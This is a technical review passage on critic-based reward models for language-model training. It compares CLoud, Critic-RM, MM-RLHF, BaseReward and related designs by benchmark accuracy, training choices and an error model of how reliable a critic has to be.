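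Three successes in ten is a low bar if the actor could succeed without help. If the actor guessed at random among four options each time it revised, a worthless critique would pass 47 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues left out most multiple-choice and true/false questions because these often caused inconsistencies. Doing so also reduces this problem, but it could still occur with any question that the actor sometimes gets right on a second attempt. A stricter filter would compare the revisions with ten attempts made without a critique, and keep the critique only if it improved the success rate.

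The filter also favours critiques that give the answer away. Liu and colleagues want their critic to identify errors without revealing answers, and they criticise an earlier system, Critic-V, for revealing them. But in one of their examples, the actor's response puts a function's maximum at x = 2, and the critique corrects this to x = 3. This is a flaw in a critic that teaches the actor to reason, but it may be an advantage in a reward model, since a critique that contains the right answer makes a wrong response easy to recognise.

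MMC's critic has a score head as well as a language-modelling head, but its loss is different. Because every solution is either right or wrong, Liu and colleagues don't need preference pairs. They use binary cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{score}} = -\big[v \log \hat v + (1-v)\log(1-\hat v)\big]$$

Here v is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and v̂ is the model's score, between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score is meaningful on its own, because it estimates the probability that the solution is correct. The system can therefore stop revising once the score passes a fixed threshold.

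The score comes from the network's state at the last token, but the description doesn't specify whether this is the last token of the solution or of the critique. If the score doesn't depend on the critique, MMC's critic isn't strictly a critic-based reward model. MMC's filter would still be useful for training a critic-based reward model in either case.

Liu and colleagues tested each part of the recipe on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions with images. They measured how often the actor's final answer was right, not preference accuracy. With an untrained critic, the actor got 58.9 per cent of the questions right. Training the critic on the unfiltered critiques raised this to 63.3 per cent, filtering the critiques raised it to 64.8, and adding the score head raised it to 68.1.

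The filter contributed 1.5 points, much less than the critiques. The 3.3 points from the score head are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues credit the head with improving both the critiques and the evaluation of answers, but it also determines when the actor stops revising, so some or all of the gain could come from not revising answers that were already correct.

### Oracle critiques or the model's own

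When a critic-based reward model is in use, its reward head receives critiques from the model's own critic. Developers can train the reward head on these on-policy critiques or on oracle critiques, which come from a human or a stronger model. Training on oracle critiques is called teacher forcing, a term borrowed from language model training, where a model learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own predictions.

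To test CLoud's use of on-policy critiques, Ankner and colleagues trained another version with the same joint loss on the 405B model's critiques. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 5.60 percentage points lower for the 8B model and 3.03 points lower for the 70B model. Both models were less accurate in every category, except for the 70B model in Chat Hard.

On-policy CLoud beat a scalar model by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 at 70B. With oracle critiques, the 8B model scored below the scalar model, and the 70B model lost about half its lead.

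The experiment changed two things at once, because the critique term also used the 405B model's critiques. The language-modelling head was therefore still trained on the larger model's critiques instead of its own. But more training on better critiques is unlikely to have made the critic much worse, so the reward head is the more likely cause of the drop in performance.

A calculation shows how a reward head can learn to rely too heavily on critiques. Suppose the network can identify the better response in 80 per cent of pairs from the prompt and response alone. Suppose also that oracle critiques favour the better response in 99 per cent of pairs, that the model's own critiques do so in only 70 per cent, and that errors in the critiques are independent of the errors the network makes without them.

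Training with the Bradley-Terry loss makes the reward head weight each piece of evidence by its reliability. The ideal weight for evidence that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1−p)). This weight is 1.39 for the network's own reading of the responses, 4.60 for an oracle critique and 0.85 for one of the model's own critiques.

Now take a pair in which the network's own reading is right and the critiques are wrong. A reward head trained on oracle critiques gives the right response a probability of

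$$\sigma(1.39 - 4.60) = 0.04$$

A reward head trained on the model's own critiques gives it

$$\sigma(1.39 - 0.85) = 0.63$$

The teacher-forced head follows the critique whenever it conflicts with the head's own reading of the responses, so its accuracy in use is 70 per cent. The on-policy head relies on its own reading in those cases and reaches 80 per cent. A scalar model, which uses no critiques, would also reach 80 per cent in this example, so under teacher forcing the critiques lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. In real data the strength of the evidence varies from pair to pair, and an on-policy head can then exceed 80 per cent by following the critique when its own reading is uncertain.

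The numbers are invented, but the model's own critiques can be bad. Ankner and colleagues print the 8B model's critique of a response that gives the wrong answer, −1. The critique calls both of the response's solutions, 2 and −1, valid, then says in the same sentence that 2 doesn't satisfy the equation, so −1 is the only valid solution. It then recommends checking that −1 satisfies the equation. The reward head, trained on critiques of similar quality, still scored the wrong answer (−0.0149) below the right one (0.0027). A head trained only on the 405B model's critiques would have had less basis for discounting such a confident mistake.

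Besides differing in their errors, two critics may differ in phrasing, length and how freely they praise. If the 405B model calls a response "generally helpful" only when it is good, a teacher-forced head may learn to reward the phrase. It would then overrate responses when paired with a critic that uses the phrase for almost everything. Both kinds of mismatch should shrink as the model's critiques become more like the oracle's, which may explain why the 70B model lost less than the 8B model, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

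Zhang and colleagues chose teacher forcing for the MM-RLHF reward model to avoid noise from the model's own critiques early in training. The concern is reasonable because their recipe trains both heads at once. At first the critic can't write useful critiques, so a reward head trained on them would learn to ignore them. By the time the critic improved, the head might already depend on the prompt and response alone. With teacher forcing, the head sees accurate critiques from the beginning, so it can learn to use them.

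Teacher forcing also takes less compute, though Zhang and colleagues don't mention this. On-policy training requires the model to write a critique of every training response. For 100,000 responses and 300-token critiques, it must generate 30 million tokens before the reward head can start learning.

The two arguments concern different stages of training. Early on, the model's own critiques may be too poor to learn from. By the end, the reward head must have learned how much weight to give them. CLoud addresses both concerns by training the critic on oracle critiques first and adding the reward head afterwards. A developer who wants to train both heads together could start with oracle critiques and gradually replace them with the model's own.

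Critic-RM falls somewhere in between. Its training critiques come from its own base model, so their style should be familiar. But the filter uses the preference labels to remove pairs on which the critiques favour the wrong response, and it can't do this in use, when there are no labels. The reward head therefore trains on more reliable critiques than it will receive later. In the derivation by Yu and colleagues, however, the score term averages over whatever the critic would write, including mistakes. Using filtered critiques for the critique term and unfiltered ones for the score term would follow the derivation more closely, but they don't report trying this.

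In the method of Ye and colleagues, the same outside language model writes the critiques for training and testing, which avoids the mismatch. The reward model can learn how reliable that critic is, even if the critic is weak.

The model that writes MMC's critiques has a correct solution to compare against, which the trained critic won't have. Imitating these critiques may teach the critic to name a specific error confidently even when it can't work out what the error is. Human annotators who have already ranked the responses also have an advantage over a critic trained on their notes.

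It is unclear how much teacher forcing lowers the MM-RLHF model's accuracy. Accuracy rose when Zhang and colleagues gave the model human critiques at inference, as would be expected if its head relied too heavily on critiques, but better critiques should also help a head trained on-policy. The model has 7 billion parameters, close to the size of the CLoud model that lost 5.60 points, but it was trained on human critiques of images and video rather than a larger model's critiques of text.

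No known study directly compares the two choices in the multimodal setting. A test could have the trained critic write new critiques of the training responses, train a second reward head on those critiques, and compare it with the first. It would need more than the 170 test pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, since a loss as big as CLoud's would change the result on only five to ten of them.

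## What the critique adds to preference accuracy

The simplest way to measure what a critique adds is to train a scalar model and a critic-based model from the same base model, on the same preference pairs, and compare their accuracy. Ankner and colleagues did this for CLoud in 2024. They tuned the learning rate and number of epochs separately for each design and trained every model with two random seeds. On RewardBench, CLoud's average accuracy was higher than the scalar model's by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points at 70 billion. CLoud led in all four categories at both sizes, and in Chat and Safety the 8B CLoud model beat the 70B scalar model.

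These are large gains, but CLoud learned from both the preference labels and the 405B model's critiques, while the scalar model had only the labels. Some of the gain may therefore come from having learned to write critiques rather than from writing one before each score. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model for images that uses critiques only in training. Its shared layers learn from 200,000 critiques by GPT-5, but its reward head scores without one. A version of CLoud built this way would show how much writing a critique before each score adds.

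### A smaller lead on different data

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison when they introduced Critic-RM. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and retrained the competing designs on Critic-RM's preference pairs, including Ye and colleagues' method, in which an outside model writes the critiques. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench with one critique per response.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
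|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Outside critic | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM, summarised critiques | 98.0 | 77.0 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM, ranked critiques | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

The scalar model's four categories actually average 86.15, so the published 86.4 slightly understates every lead over it.

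The abstract of the Critic-RM paper claims an improvement of 3.7 to 7.3 per cent, but these are relative gains. Critic-RM leads the scalar model by 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points, which is 3.7 to 4.7 per cent of the scalar model's score of 86.4. The 7.3 per cent comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct prompted as a judge, rather than with the scalar model. CLoud's headline gains of 4.65 and 5.84 are in percentage points, so comparing them directly with Critic-RM's percentages makes Critic-RM look better than it is.

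In this comparison, CLoud's lead over the scalar model was only 1.2 points. One likely reason is that the base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, already had much of the practice in judging an assistant's answers that learning to write critiques provides. Ankner and colleagues started from Llama-3 models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so learning to write critiques gave CLoud practice that the scalar model never got.

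The data also differed. A language model chose the winners in all of CLoud's original pairs, while people supplied many of Critic-RM's labels. Yu and colleagues' scalar model was much more accurate than the original 70B one, which scored roughly 77 per cent, judging by the published charts. CLoud therefore had less room to improve on it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CLoud originally removed about a quarter of the scalar model's errors and here it removed less than a tenth. A team that reimplements a competing method may also tune it less carefully than its inventors did. No published experiment separates these causes.

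Critic-RM's filter removes pairs whose critiques favour the wrong response. If the scalar model trained on the unfiltered pairs, cleaner data could explain part of Critic-RM's lead. Training a scalar model on only the filtered pairs would show whether it does.

Critiques improved accuracy more on Safety than on Reasoning, which consists of maths and code. CLoud gained almost all of its lead over the scalar model on Safety and was slightly worse on Reasoning. Critic-RM improved by more than 10 points on Safety and by 0.9 to 2.6 on Reasoning. This pattern is odd if critiques help mainly by allowing more steps of computation, because Reasoning should then benefit most.

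Scalar models trained on other data were also competitive at the time. Yu and colleagues list one from Cohere at 89.4 per cent and Nemotron-RM, which has 340 billion parameters, at 92.0. Critic-RM reached 91.0 at best, when it averaged the scores from 32 critiques.

### Unfamiliar tests and fewer labels

Because a reward model in use will score responses unlike those it trained on, Yu and colleagues tested the same models on three collections of preferences from outside their training data. One of these, CrossEval, covers abilities such as coding and tool use, separately and in combination. The scalar model averaged 70.1 per cent on it, CLoud 72.0 and Critic-RM 73.0 to 74.7. The improvement was largest on tasks that combine coding with reasoning, where the scalar model scored 68.3 and the better version of Critic-RM 79.3. But on tasks that combine tool use with reasoning, no critic-based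 model beat the scalar model's 72.0.

The differences were smaller on the other two collections. On QA Feedback, the scalar model scored 58.3, CLoud 59.2 and Critic-RM a little over 60. On SHP, the Reddit preferences, CLoud scored 64.8, slightly below the scalar model's 65.1, while Critic-RM scored 66.2 to 67.9. So a critique doesn't reliably help on unfamiliar data, though Critic-RM's average was higher than the scalar model's on all three collections.

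When Yu and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with no further training, to judge the responses, it scored 71.8 per cent on CrossEval, better than the scalar model built from it. On RewardBench it scored worse than the scalar model, 84.0 per cent against 86.4. Training the scalar model apparently improved its judgement on familiar kinds of pairs but made it somewhat worse on others. A critic-based model may lose less because it still writes assessments, which the base model could already do.

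This may also explain why Critic-RM needs fewer preference labels. Yu and colleagues trained each design on 10, 30, 50 and 100 per cent of the data, and Critic-RM was the most accurate at every size. They report that it surpassed the scalar model with a tenth of the labels, apparently even when the scalar model was trained on all of them. If the base model can already pick the better response in 84 per cent of RewardBench pairs, the labels are mainly needed to correct its judgement and train the reward head to turn critiques into scores. A scalar model starts with a random reward head and no written assessment, so it has more to learn from the labels.

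That matters most when labels are scarce. A developer with millions of labels could train a scalar model on them instead and avoid generating a critique for every response.

### A comparison that the scalar model won

Nearly all the results above, which date from 2024 and early 2025, favour critiques. *BaseReward* (Zhang et al., September 2025) compared all three families on questions about images and got the opposite result. It trained each model on the same roughly 200,000 preference pairs, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which handles text and images, as the default base model. The critic-based model followed the MM-RLHF design.

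On both VL-Reward Bench and Multimodal RewardBench, the critic-based model scored below the scalar model and a generative model that writes only a digit for the better response, neither of which writes anything before its verdict. It also scored below R1-Reward, which reasons at length first. On VL-Reward Bench, the critic-based model averaged 62.8 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the scalar model, 73.1 for the digit-only model and 71.4 for R1-Reward. On Multimodal RewardBench, it scored 60.4 per cent, compared with 76.8 for R1-Reward, 71.2 for the digit-only model and 70.0 for the scalar model.

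Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the critiques, which GPT-4o wrote for the comparison in place of human annotators. The reward head may also have contributed. In another of their experiments, a scalar model scored 70.3 on VL-Reward Bench with a single-layer head and 75.6 with a two-layer head. The scalar model in the main comparison also scored 75.6, so it may have had the two-layer head. If the critic-based model had a single-layer head, the difference in heads could account for up to five points of the 12.8-point gap.

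The results on Multimodal RewardBench are less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, a scalar model with the same training data scores 61.7 or 67.9 instead of 70.0. The lower of these scores would shrink its lead over the critic-based model to 1.3 points. The scalar model's score on VL-Reward Bench is the same throughout the paper.

The critic-based model did beat the scalar model by a wide margin in one category, safety and bias, where it scored 78.5 per cent and the scalar model scored 42.9, which is worse than guessing. Critiques also helped most on safety in the tests by Yu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that generative models do well on safety because they use knowledge already in the base model, and the same is probably true of a critic. If the base model can explain why an answer is dangerous, the critic can include that explanation in its critique even if few of its preference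 pairs involved safety.

More suitable training pairs can also improve safety scores without critiques. When Zhang and colleagues trained scalar models on other datasets, one reached 94.7 per cent on safety using only text preferences, and another reached 97.7 per cent using multimodal ones. A large safety gain from critiques may therefore reflect gaps in the preference data more than the limits of scalar models.

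Zhang and colleagues chose the scalar design for their final model, BaseReward, because it was accurate, simple and efficient to run. They trained it on 2.8 million pairs. It picked the preferred response in 91.8 per cent of the pairs in MM-RLHF's benchmark, compared with 82 per cent for the original MM-RLHF reward model. This compares finished systems trained on very different amounts of data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the critique.

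### The move to written verdicts

By 2026, most new work on reward models that reason in writing had dropped the reward head. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards generative reward models. *EnGRICH* divides the field into scalar and generative models and treats Critic-RM as earlier work.

Written verdicts are convenient for reinforcement learning because the model can write its reasoning, pick A or B, and be rewarded if the pick matches the label, without needing example critiques to imitate. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge stories, using labels from a larger reference judge. The model agreed with the labels 60.0 per cent of the time before training, 64.7 per cent after imitating the reasoning of a 32B model, and 83.2 per cent after reinforcement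 learning. CLoud and Critic-RM both learned their critiques by imitation, so this comparison suggests that reinforcement learning might have made them considerably more accurate, but it covers only one model size and one kind of writing.

The system built by Wu and colleagues gives a fairly direct measure of what reasoning adds to a written verdict, because it can answer A or B immediately or reason first if it isn't confident. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 77.6 per cent across three benchmarks when it always answered immediately and 84.2 when it always reasoned. This gain of 6.6 points is close to CLoud's original 5.84. Both scores come from the same trained network, but it had received reinforcement learning only for the reasoning mode, which may have widened the gap. Reasoning only when unsure used 22.5 per cent fewer tokens than always reasoning and gave almost the same accuracy,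 84.3, so many pairs evidently don't need a critique.

Scalar models have improved as well. The 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model from 2025, averaged 83.2 per cent on the same three benchmarks, only 1.1 points below the system that reasons when unsure. It scored higher on RewardBench (93.7 against 92.0) and slightly higher on JudgeBench, a set of difficult tasks with objective answers. It also beat the 2024 RewardBench score of the 70B Critic-RM. Both 2025 systems start from Qwen3 models, but according to Wu and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on 20 million annotations and their own system on 20,000 examples. This fits the data-efficiency result for Critic-RM, since a scalar model can come close to a reasoning one if it trains on far more labels.

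The scalar model's clear loss was on RM-Bench, where it scored 82.6 and the reasoning system scored 87.9. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small differences in content regardless of style. In its hard pairs, the worse response has the more appealing style. Wu and colleagues find that generative models do better than scalar ones on these hard pairs and worse on the easy ones. *Think Twice* (2025) reports a more extreme case of this pattern, a 70B scalar model that scored 95.1 per cent on RewardBench but only 70.9 on RM-Bench. A lead on RewardBench, where CLoud and Critic-RM reported their main results, is therefore weak evidence of better performance on harder comparisons.

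The type of task matters too. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judgements of long responses, many strong generative models get middling scores on most subsets but exceed 90 per cent accuracy on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models reach only around 70 per cent. The argument about serial computation predicts this pattern, which is much clearer here than in the RewardBench results for CLoud.

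Written reasoning may also help larger models more. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that scalar models do better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little from growing to 70 billion, whereas generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. CLoud's advantage was also larger at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion. If better models write more useful critiques, comparisons between small models will tend to understate the value of critiques.

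RewardBench 2 doesn't yet show how critic-based models compare with other reward models. *EnGRICH* reports scores for six public reward models, ranging from 51 to 73 per cent, but not for CLoud or Critic-RM. Malik and colleagues also warn that a high score on their benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well for RLHF.

### A reward head with a better-trained critic

In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) keep the reward head because its scores are more flexible than written ones. Their model, LatentRM, uses two copies of a 4B language model. One writes criteria, an assessment of each response and a mark out of ten. The other has the reward head, which computes each response's score from the network's state just before the written mark, so it can't simply copy that mark.

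The copy that writes the critiques learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-probability of the correct ranking under the scores. In the invented maths example, the right answer has a 95 per cent chance of winning if the critique finds the sign error and 55 per cent if it doesn't, so the rewards are ln 0.95 (−0.05) and ln 0.55 (−0.60). If the model samples one critique of each kind, the average reward is about −0.32, so training makes the better critique more likely and the worse one less likely. The reward head trains on the same fresh critiques. Reinforcement learning can directly teach the critic to write more useful critiques, which the joint loss used for CLoud and Critic-RM can't do.

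Lee and colleagues measure accuracy with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. With two responses and no ties, an average τ of 0.6 means the model ranks 80 per cent of pairs correctly. Across the whole test set, τ was 0.673 for the scalar model, 0.588 for a generative model and 0.712 for LatentRM. On science and code questions, the scalar model's result corresponds to 80.0 per cent accuracy and LatentRM's to 85.6 per cent. The generative model, which reasons before writing a score, did worse than the scalar model in all five subject areas.

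Most of LatentRM's gain seems to come from combining written reasoning with a reward head, not from its particular training objective. A version that rewarded the critic for its own written ranking, separately from the reward head, reached 0.706.

The test set may also favour models that reason. Before splitting the data into training and test sets, Lee and colleagues discarded the 40 per cent of examples that simple networks could predict best from surface features such as vocabulary and style. They wanted to prevent reward models from learning shortcuts, but the filtering also removed examples on which a scalar model should do well.

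Even so, the scalar model scored higher on safety, with a τ of 0.929 against LatentRM's 0.850, which means it ranked roughly 96 per cent of pairs correctly against 92. The training data here included more than 4,000 safety examples from the same source as the test, and the large safety advantage that critiques had in earlier comparisons disappeared.

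## How a weak critic limits the whole model

In *BaseReward*, a critic-based model did worse than a scalar one, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the quality of its critiques. A simple calculation shows how good a critic must be to be worth using.

### How often the critic has to be right

Call the critiques of a response pair sound if both of them assess their responses accurately. Let q be the share of pairs with sound critiques, a_s the model's preference accuracy on those pairs, and a_u its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then

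$$A = q\,a_s + (1-q)\,a_u$$

The MM-RLHF reward model supplies two of the numbers needed. It reached 93 per cent with human critiques, which can stand in for sound ones, and a scalar version of it reached 75 per cent. Nobody has measured its accuracy with unsound critiques. The 60 per cent used here is an assumption, a little better than guessing because the reward head also has access to the prompt and the response. The critic-based model beats the scalar one if

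$$0.93\,q + 0.60\,(1-q) > 0.75$$

which gives q > 0.15/0.33, or just over 45 per cent. A critic that is sound on only 30 per cent of pairs would bring accuracy down to 70 per cent, and the developer would do better without it. Above the threshold, every 10 points of q add 3.3 points of accuracy. The MM-RLHF model scored 85 per cent with its own critiques, which would correspond to a q of about 76 per cent.

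The threshold depends heavily on the assumed 60 per cent accuracy with unsound critiques. If that accuracy were 70 per cent, the critic would need to be sound on only 22 per cent of pairs. If it were 50 per cent, the critic would need to be sound on 58 per cent. Some critiques are worse than uninformative because they confidently praise the wrong response. If these lowered the accuracy to 30 per cent, the critic would need to be sound on 71 per cent of pairs.

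A better scalar model also raises the threshold. The critic has to be sound on 76 per cent of pairs if the baseline is 85 per cent instead of 75. The same critic could therefore help a developer who has few preference labels but harm one who has many.

The critic writes about each response separately, so comparing a pair requires two sound critiques. If the critic is sound on a share p of responses and its failures are independent, the share of pairs with two sound critiques is q = p², and p must exceed about 67 per cent for q to exceed 45 per cent. This slightly overstates the requirement, since one critique that catches a serious error may be enough to decide the pair.

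The formula also assumes that the critic's failures are unrelated to the difficulty of the pair, which is probably wrong. Critics are likely to fail most often on hard pairs, and a scalar model would get many of those wrong too. If the scalar model also scored only 60 per cent on the pairs with unsound critiques, the critic would not reduce accuracy on those pairs, and even a critic that is rarely sound would be worth having (ignoring the cost of running it). The 45 per cent is therefore only a rough guide.

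### Better critiques in MM-RLHF

The most direct evidence comes from *MM-RLHF*, in which Zhang and colleagues varied the critiques and measured the effect on preference accuracy. They trained three reward models from the same base model, LLaVA-OV-7B. The first learned only to score pairs, the second also learned to write critiques from the annotators' terse notes, and the third learned from versions of those notes that GPT-4o had expanded. They then retested the third model with human critiques in place of its own.

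The table shows percentages. ACC+ is the share of test questions for which the model ranked every pair of responses correctly, so a single misranked pair makes the whole question count as wrong.

| Critiques | Multiple choice | Long answers | Short answers | Safety | Video | All pairs | ACC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | 79 | 69 | 70 | 75 | 50 |
| Critic trained on terse notes | 83 | 92 | 68 | 69 | 80 | 79 | 57 |
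| Critic trained on expanded notes | 93 | 100 | 71 | 66 | 92 | 85 | 67 |
| Human critiques at test time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 69 | 92 | 93 | 87 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an effective critic is essential to reward modelling. Accuracy rises at every step in the last two columns, which supports their conclusion.

The results are more mixed within categories. On short answers, the model ranked 68 and 71 per cent of pairs correctly with the two trained critics, compared with 79 per cent without a critic and 100 per cent with human critiques. The critic trained on terse notes also lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the one trained on expanded notes lowered it slightly on safety.

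Short answers best illustrate a weak critic in this experiment. This category contains questions, often about something simple in an image, that GPT-4o answered in fewer than 128 characters. Whether such an answer is correct tends to depend on one visible fact. If the critic misreads the image, its critique states the mistake as a finding and has little else to discuss. Training on better critiques may not fix this, because Zhang and colleagues kept the vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images, frozen throughout training.

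The error model gives a similar result. If accuracy on short answers is 100 per cent with sound critiques and 60 per cent with unsound ones, the critic must write sound critiques for 48 per cent of pairs to match the scalar model's 79 per cent accuracy. The critic-based model's observed accuracy of 71 per cent implies that the critiques were sound for only about 27 per cent of pairs. On long answers, the model ranked every pair correctly with the critic trained on expanded notes, so that critic was evidently good enough.

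### Counting the pairs

The test set is small. Zhang and colleagues describe it as ten examples from each category, but the ACC+ figures for safety are all multiples of one sixth, and the totals fit 46 questions rather than 50. *BaseReward* reports results on the same test set to two decimal places, which imply 42 multiple-choice pairs, 37 with long answers, 34 with short answers, 32 on safety and 25 on video. These add up to the stated 170.

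With these counts, the category figures reproduce the printed totals in three of the four rows. The exception is the model without critiques, which ranked every pair correctly for 8 multiple-choice, 4 long-answer, 6 short-answer, 2 safety and 6 video questions. That makes 26 of 46, or 57 per cent, compared with the printed 50. Its accuracy over all pairs comes to about 77 per cent, compared with the printed 75.

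Either the totals or some of the category figures must be wrong. The 70 per cent for video is suspicious, since 17 correct pairs out of 25 would give 68 per cent and 18 would give 72. If the totals are wrong, the critic trained on terse notes did not improve ACC+, and the one trained on expanded notes improved it by 11 points instead of 17. A scalar baseline of 77 per cent would also raise the threshold in the error model from 45 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

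Going from no critiques to the better trained critic added about 13 correct pairs, 11 of them from long answers. Replacing the model's critiques with human ones added another 14, of which 10 came from short answers, 3 from multiple choice and 1 from safety. So the overall rise from 75 to 93 per cent combines two separate results, each based largely on ten questions. The pairs within a question also aren't independent, because a critic that misreads an image can get every pair that involves the misread detail wrong. The 170 pairs therefore provide less evidence than 170 independent tests would.

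Reported scores for the same system vary somewhat. *BaseReward* lists the MM-RLHF reward model at 82 per cent for all pairs and 63 for ACC+, compared with 85 and 67 in the original paper. The two papers differ by only four pairs and two questions, but the apparent ACC+ gain over the model without critiques was only five questions.

It is also unclear how much data the models in the table above were trained on. Zhang and colleagues used the full dataset for their main results and a fifth of it for ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its effect), and they don't list this table among those that used the full dataset. If all three models were trained on the smaller sample, the comparison is fair, but the scalar model had few labels to learn from, and critiques tend to help most when labels are scarce.

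### When the critique gives away the answer

A more basic problem with the 93 per cent figure is that the annotators' critiques may reveal their ranking. Annotators had to justify both the individual scores and the ranking in writing, and a justification can easily include the result, for example by calling a response the best of the four. A reward head that has learned to use critiques would then only have to copy the ranking.

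Leakage is hard to define for questions of fact. An accurate critique of a wrong short answer has to point out that the answer is wrong, and the preference follows from that. The 100 per cent on short answers is therefore expected from any critic that could see the image properly, and it would be unfair to call it leakage. But with long descriptions, both responses may be accurate and the annotator may simply like one better, and a critic can't tell which one from the responses.

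Annotators who had broken a tie by adding an error to a good response also knew where the error was. If the test set includes such pairs, a critic reading the response for the first time can't be expected to match the human critiques of them.

*MM-RLHF* doesn't measure how much of the gain came from this knowledge, but *CriticSearch* (2025) tests something similar for search agents, language models that answer questions by running a series of searches. Its critic is also a language model. It judges each step after the fact and normally receives the correct answer and the rest of the agent's steps. Without the correct answer, the critic agreed with human annotators somewhat less often, but its judgements were still more accurate than rewards based only on whether the agent's final answer was right. However, it still received the agent's later steps, an advantage that a critic of finished responses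 lacks.

The safety results are evidence that the human critiques did not fully reveal the ranking. If they had, accuracy on safety should have risen along with accuracy in the other categories. With human critiques it was 69 per cent, the same as with no critiques, and the model ranked every pair correctly for only one safety question in six.

It also shows that something other than the critic can limit the model. Scalar models in *BaseReward* later scored 81 and 91 per cent on the same 32 pairs, so the safety rankings were consistent enough to predict. The obstacle in *MM-RLHF* was more likely one that better critiques couldn't have fixed, either a reward head that apparently hadn't learned to turn a critique of a safety answer into a score or training data in which safety made up about 2,000 of 30,000 questions.

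Two later scalar models, the individual versions of BaseReward, scored 91 and 92 per cent overall without any critiques, close to the 93 per cent reached with human critiques. They had far more preference data and newer base models. A better critic is therefore not the only way to approach 93 per cent. On ACC+, however, the two models scored 78 and 80, and the human critiques still lead by seven points.

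### A claim about human-trained critics

Zhang and colleagues state in *BaseReward* that the original MM-RLHF model did slightly better than their reimplementation because the original had learned from human critiques instead of GPT-4o's.

On VL-Reward Bench, the paper's own results show the opposite. The original model averaged 51.0 per cent over the three categories, and the reimplementation averaged 62.8. The comparison therefore can't support the claim about human critiques. Nor does it show that GPT-4o writes better critiques than people do, because the reimplementation also used a newer base model and a different mix of data.

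How far the reimplementation trails the scalar model also depends on how the scores are averaged. On Multimodal RewardBench, the printed overall scores are 60.4 per cent for the reimplementation and 70.0 per cent for the scalar model. The plain averages of the seven categories are 63.9 and 64.5, because the reimplementation's large lead on safety nearly offsets its losses elsewhere. On VL-Reward Bench, the deficit is large by any average.

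More importantly, the experiment included only one critic-based model. To show that its critic was the bottleneck, one would have to improve the critic and change nothing else.

### Six outside critics

Ye and colleagues trained reward models from three starting points with critiques from six outside language models, and compared each with a model that received no critiques. They tested each reward model with the critic it was trained with, so a mismatch between training and use can't explain the differences.

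They also graded most of the critics with MetaCritique, which uses GPT-4's critiques as a reference. Its precision score estimates the share of a critique's claims that are factually correct. The table lists the critics in order of precision and gives each reward model's unweighted average across the four RewardBench categories, calculated from the published category results. All figures are percentages.

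| Critic | Precision | Llama 2 base, 7B | Command base, 35B | Command R, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 63.0 | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 69.3 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| Command R | 71.1 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 76.7 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | reference | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

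For the two base models, the results roughly match the error model's predictions. Accuracy was highest with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, second highest with Command R+'s, and lowest with the weakest critic's. Ye and colleagues report gains of 16 and 14 points with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, but the category results give gains of 8.3 and 11.5 points, or about 12 for both models when the categories are weighted by their number of prompts.

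The average understates the harm that the weakest critic did to the smallest reward model. With critiques from the 7B Llama 2 Chat, accuracy fell by 15 points on Chat Hard, 21 on Safety and 11 on Reasoning. The average loss was under 3 points only because accuracy on Chat rose from 20 to 57 per cent. Since 20 per cent is much worse than guessing, the model without critiques had probably picked up a misleading feature from its few training pairs, and almost any additional text might have disrupted its reliance on that feature.

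Command R, the last starting point, is the Command base model after further training that included a large amount of preference data. It judged responses well without critiques, and five of the six critics made it worse, by up to 8 points. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the average by 0.9 points, but this becomes a small loss when the categories are weighted by their number of prompts. These results fit the error model, which predicts that fewer critics will help as the baseline improves.

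Errors in the critiques don't by themselves explain why a reward model that could also see the response lost 8 points instead of learning to ignore the critiques. Training lasted only 155 steps, which may have been too few to learn which critiques to discount. Command R also hadn't learned to judge responses with critiques attached, so the added text may have made it harder to use what it already knew about preferences. If so, part of the loss came from the format rather than the errors.

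The results for Command R+ also show that precision alone doesn't determine how useful a critique is to a particular reward model. Its critiques were the most precise of those from the five graded critics and gave the second-best results with both base models, but they gave the worst result with Command R. They lowered that model's accuracy on Reasoning from 90 to 73 per cent, while Command R's own, less precise critiques lowered it only to 88. Each combination appears to be a single run, so chance may have contributed to these differences.

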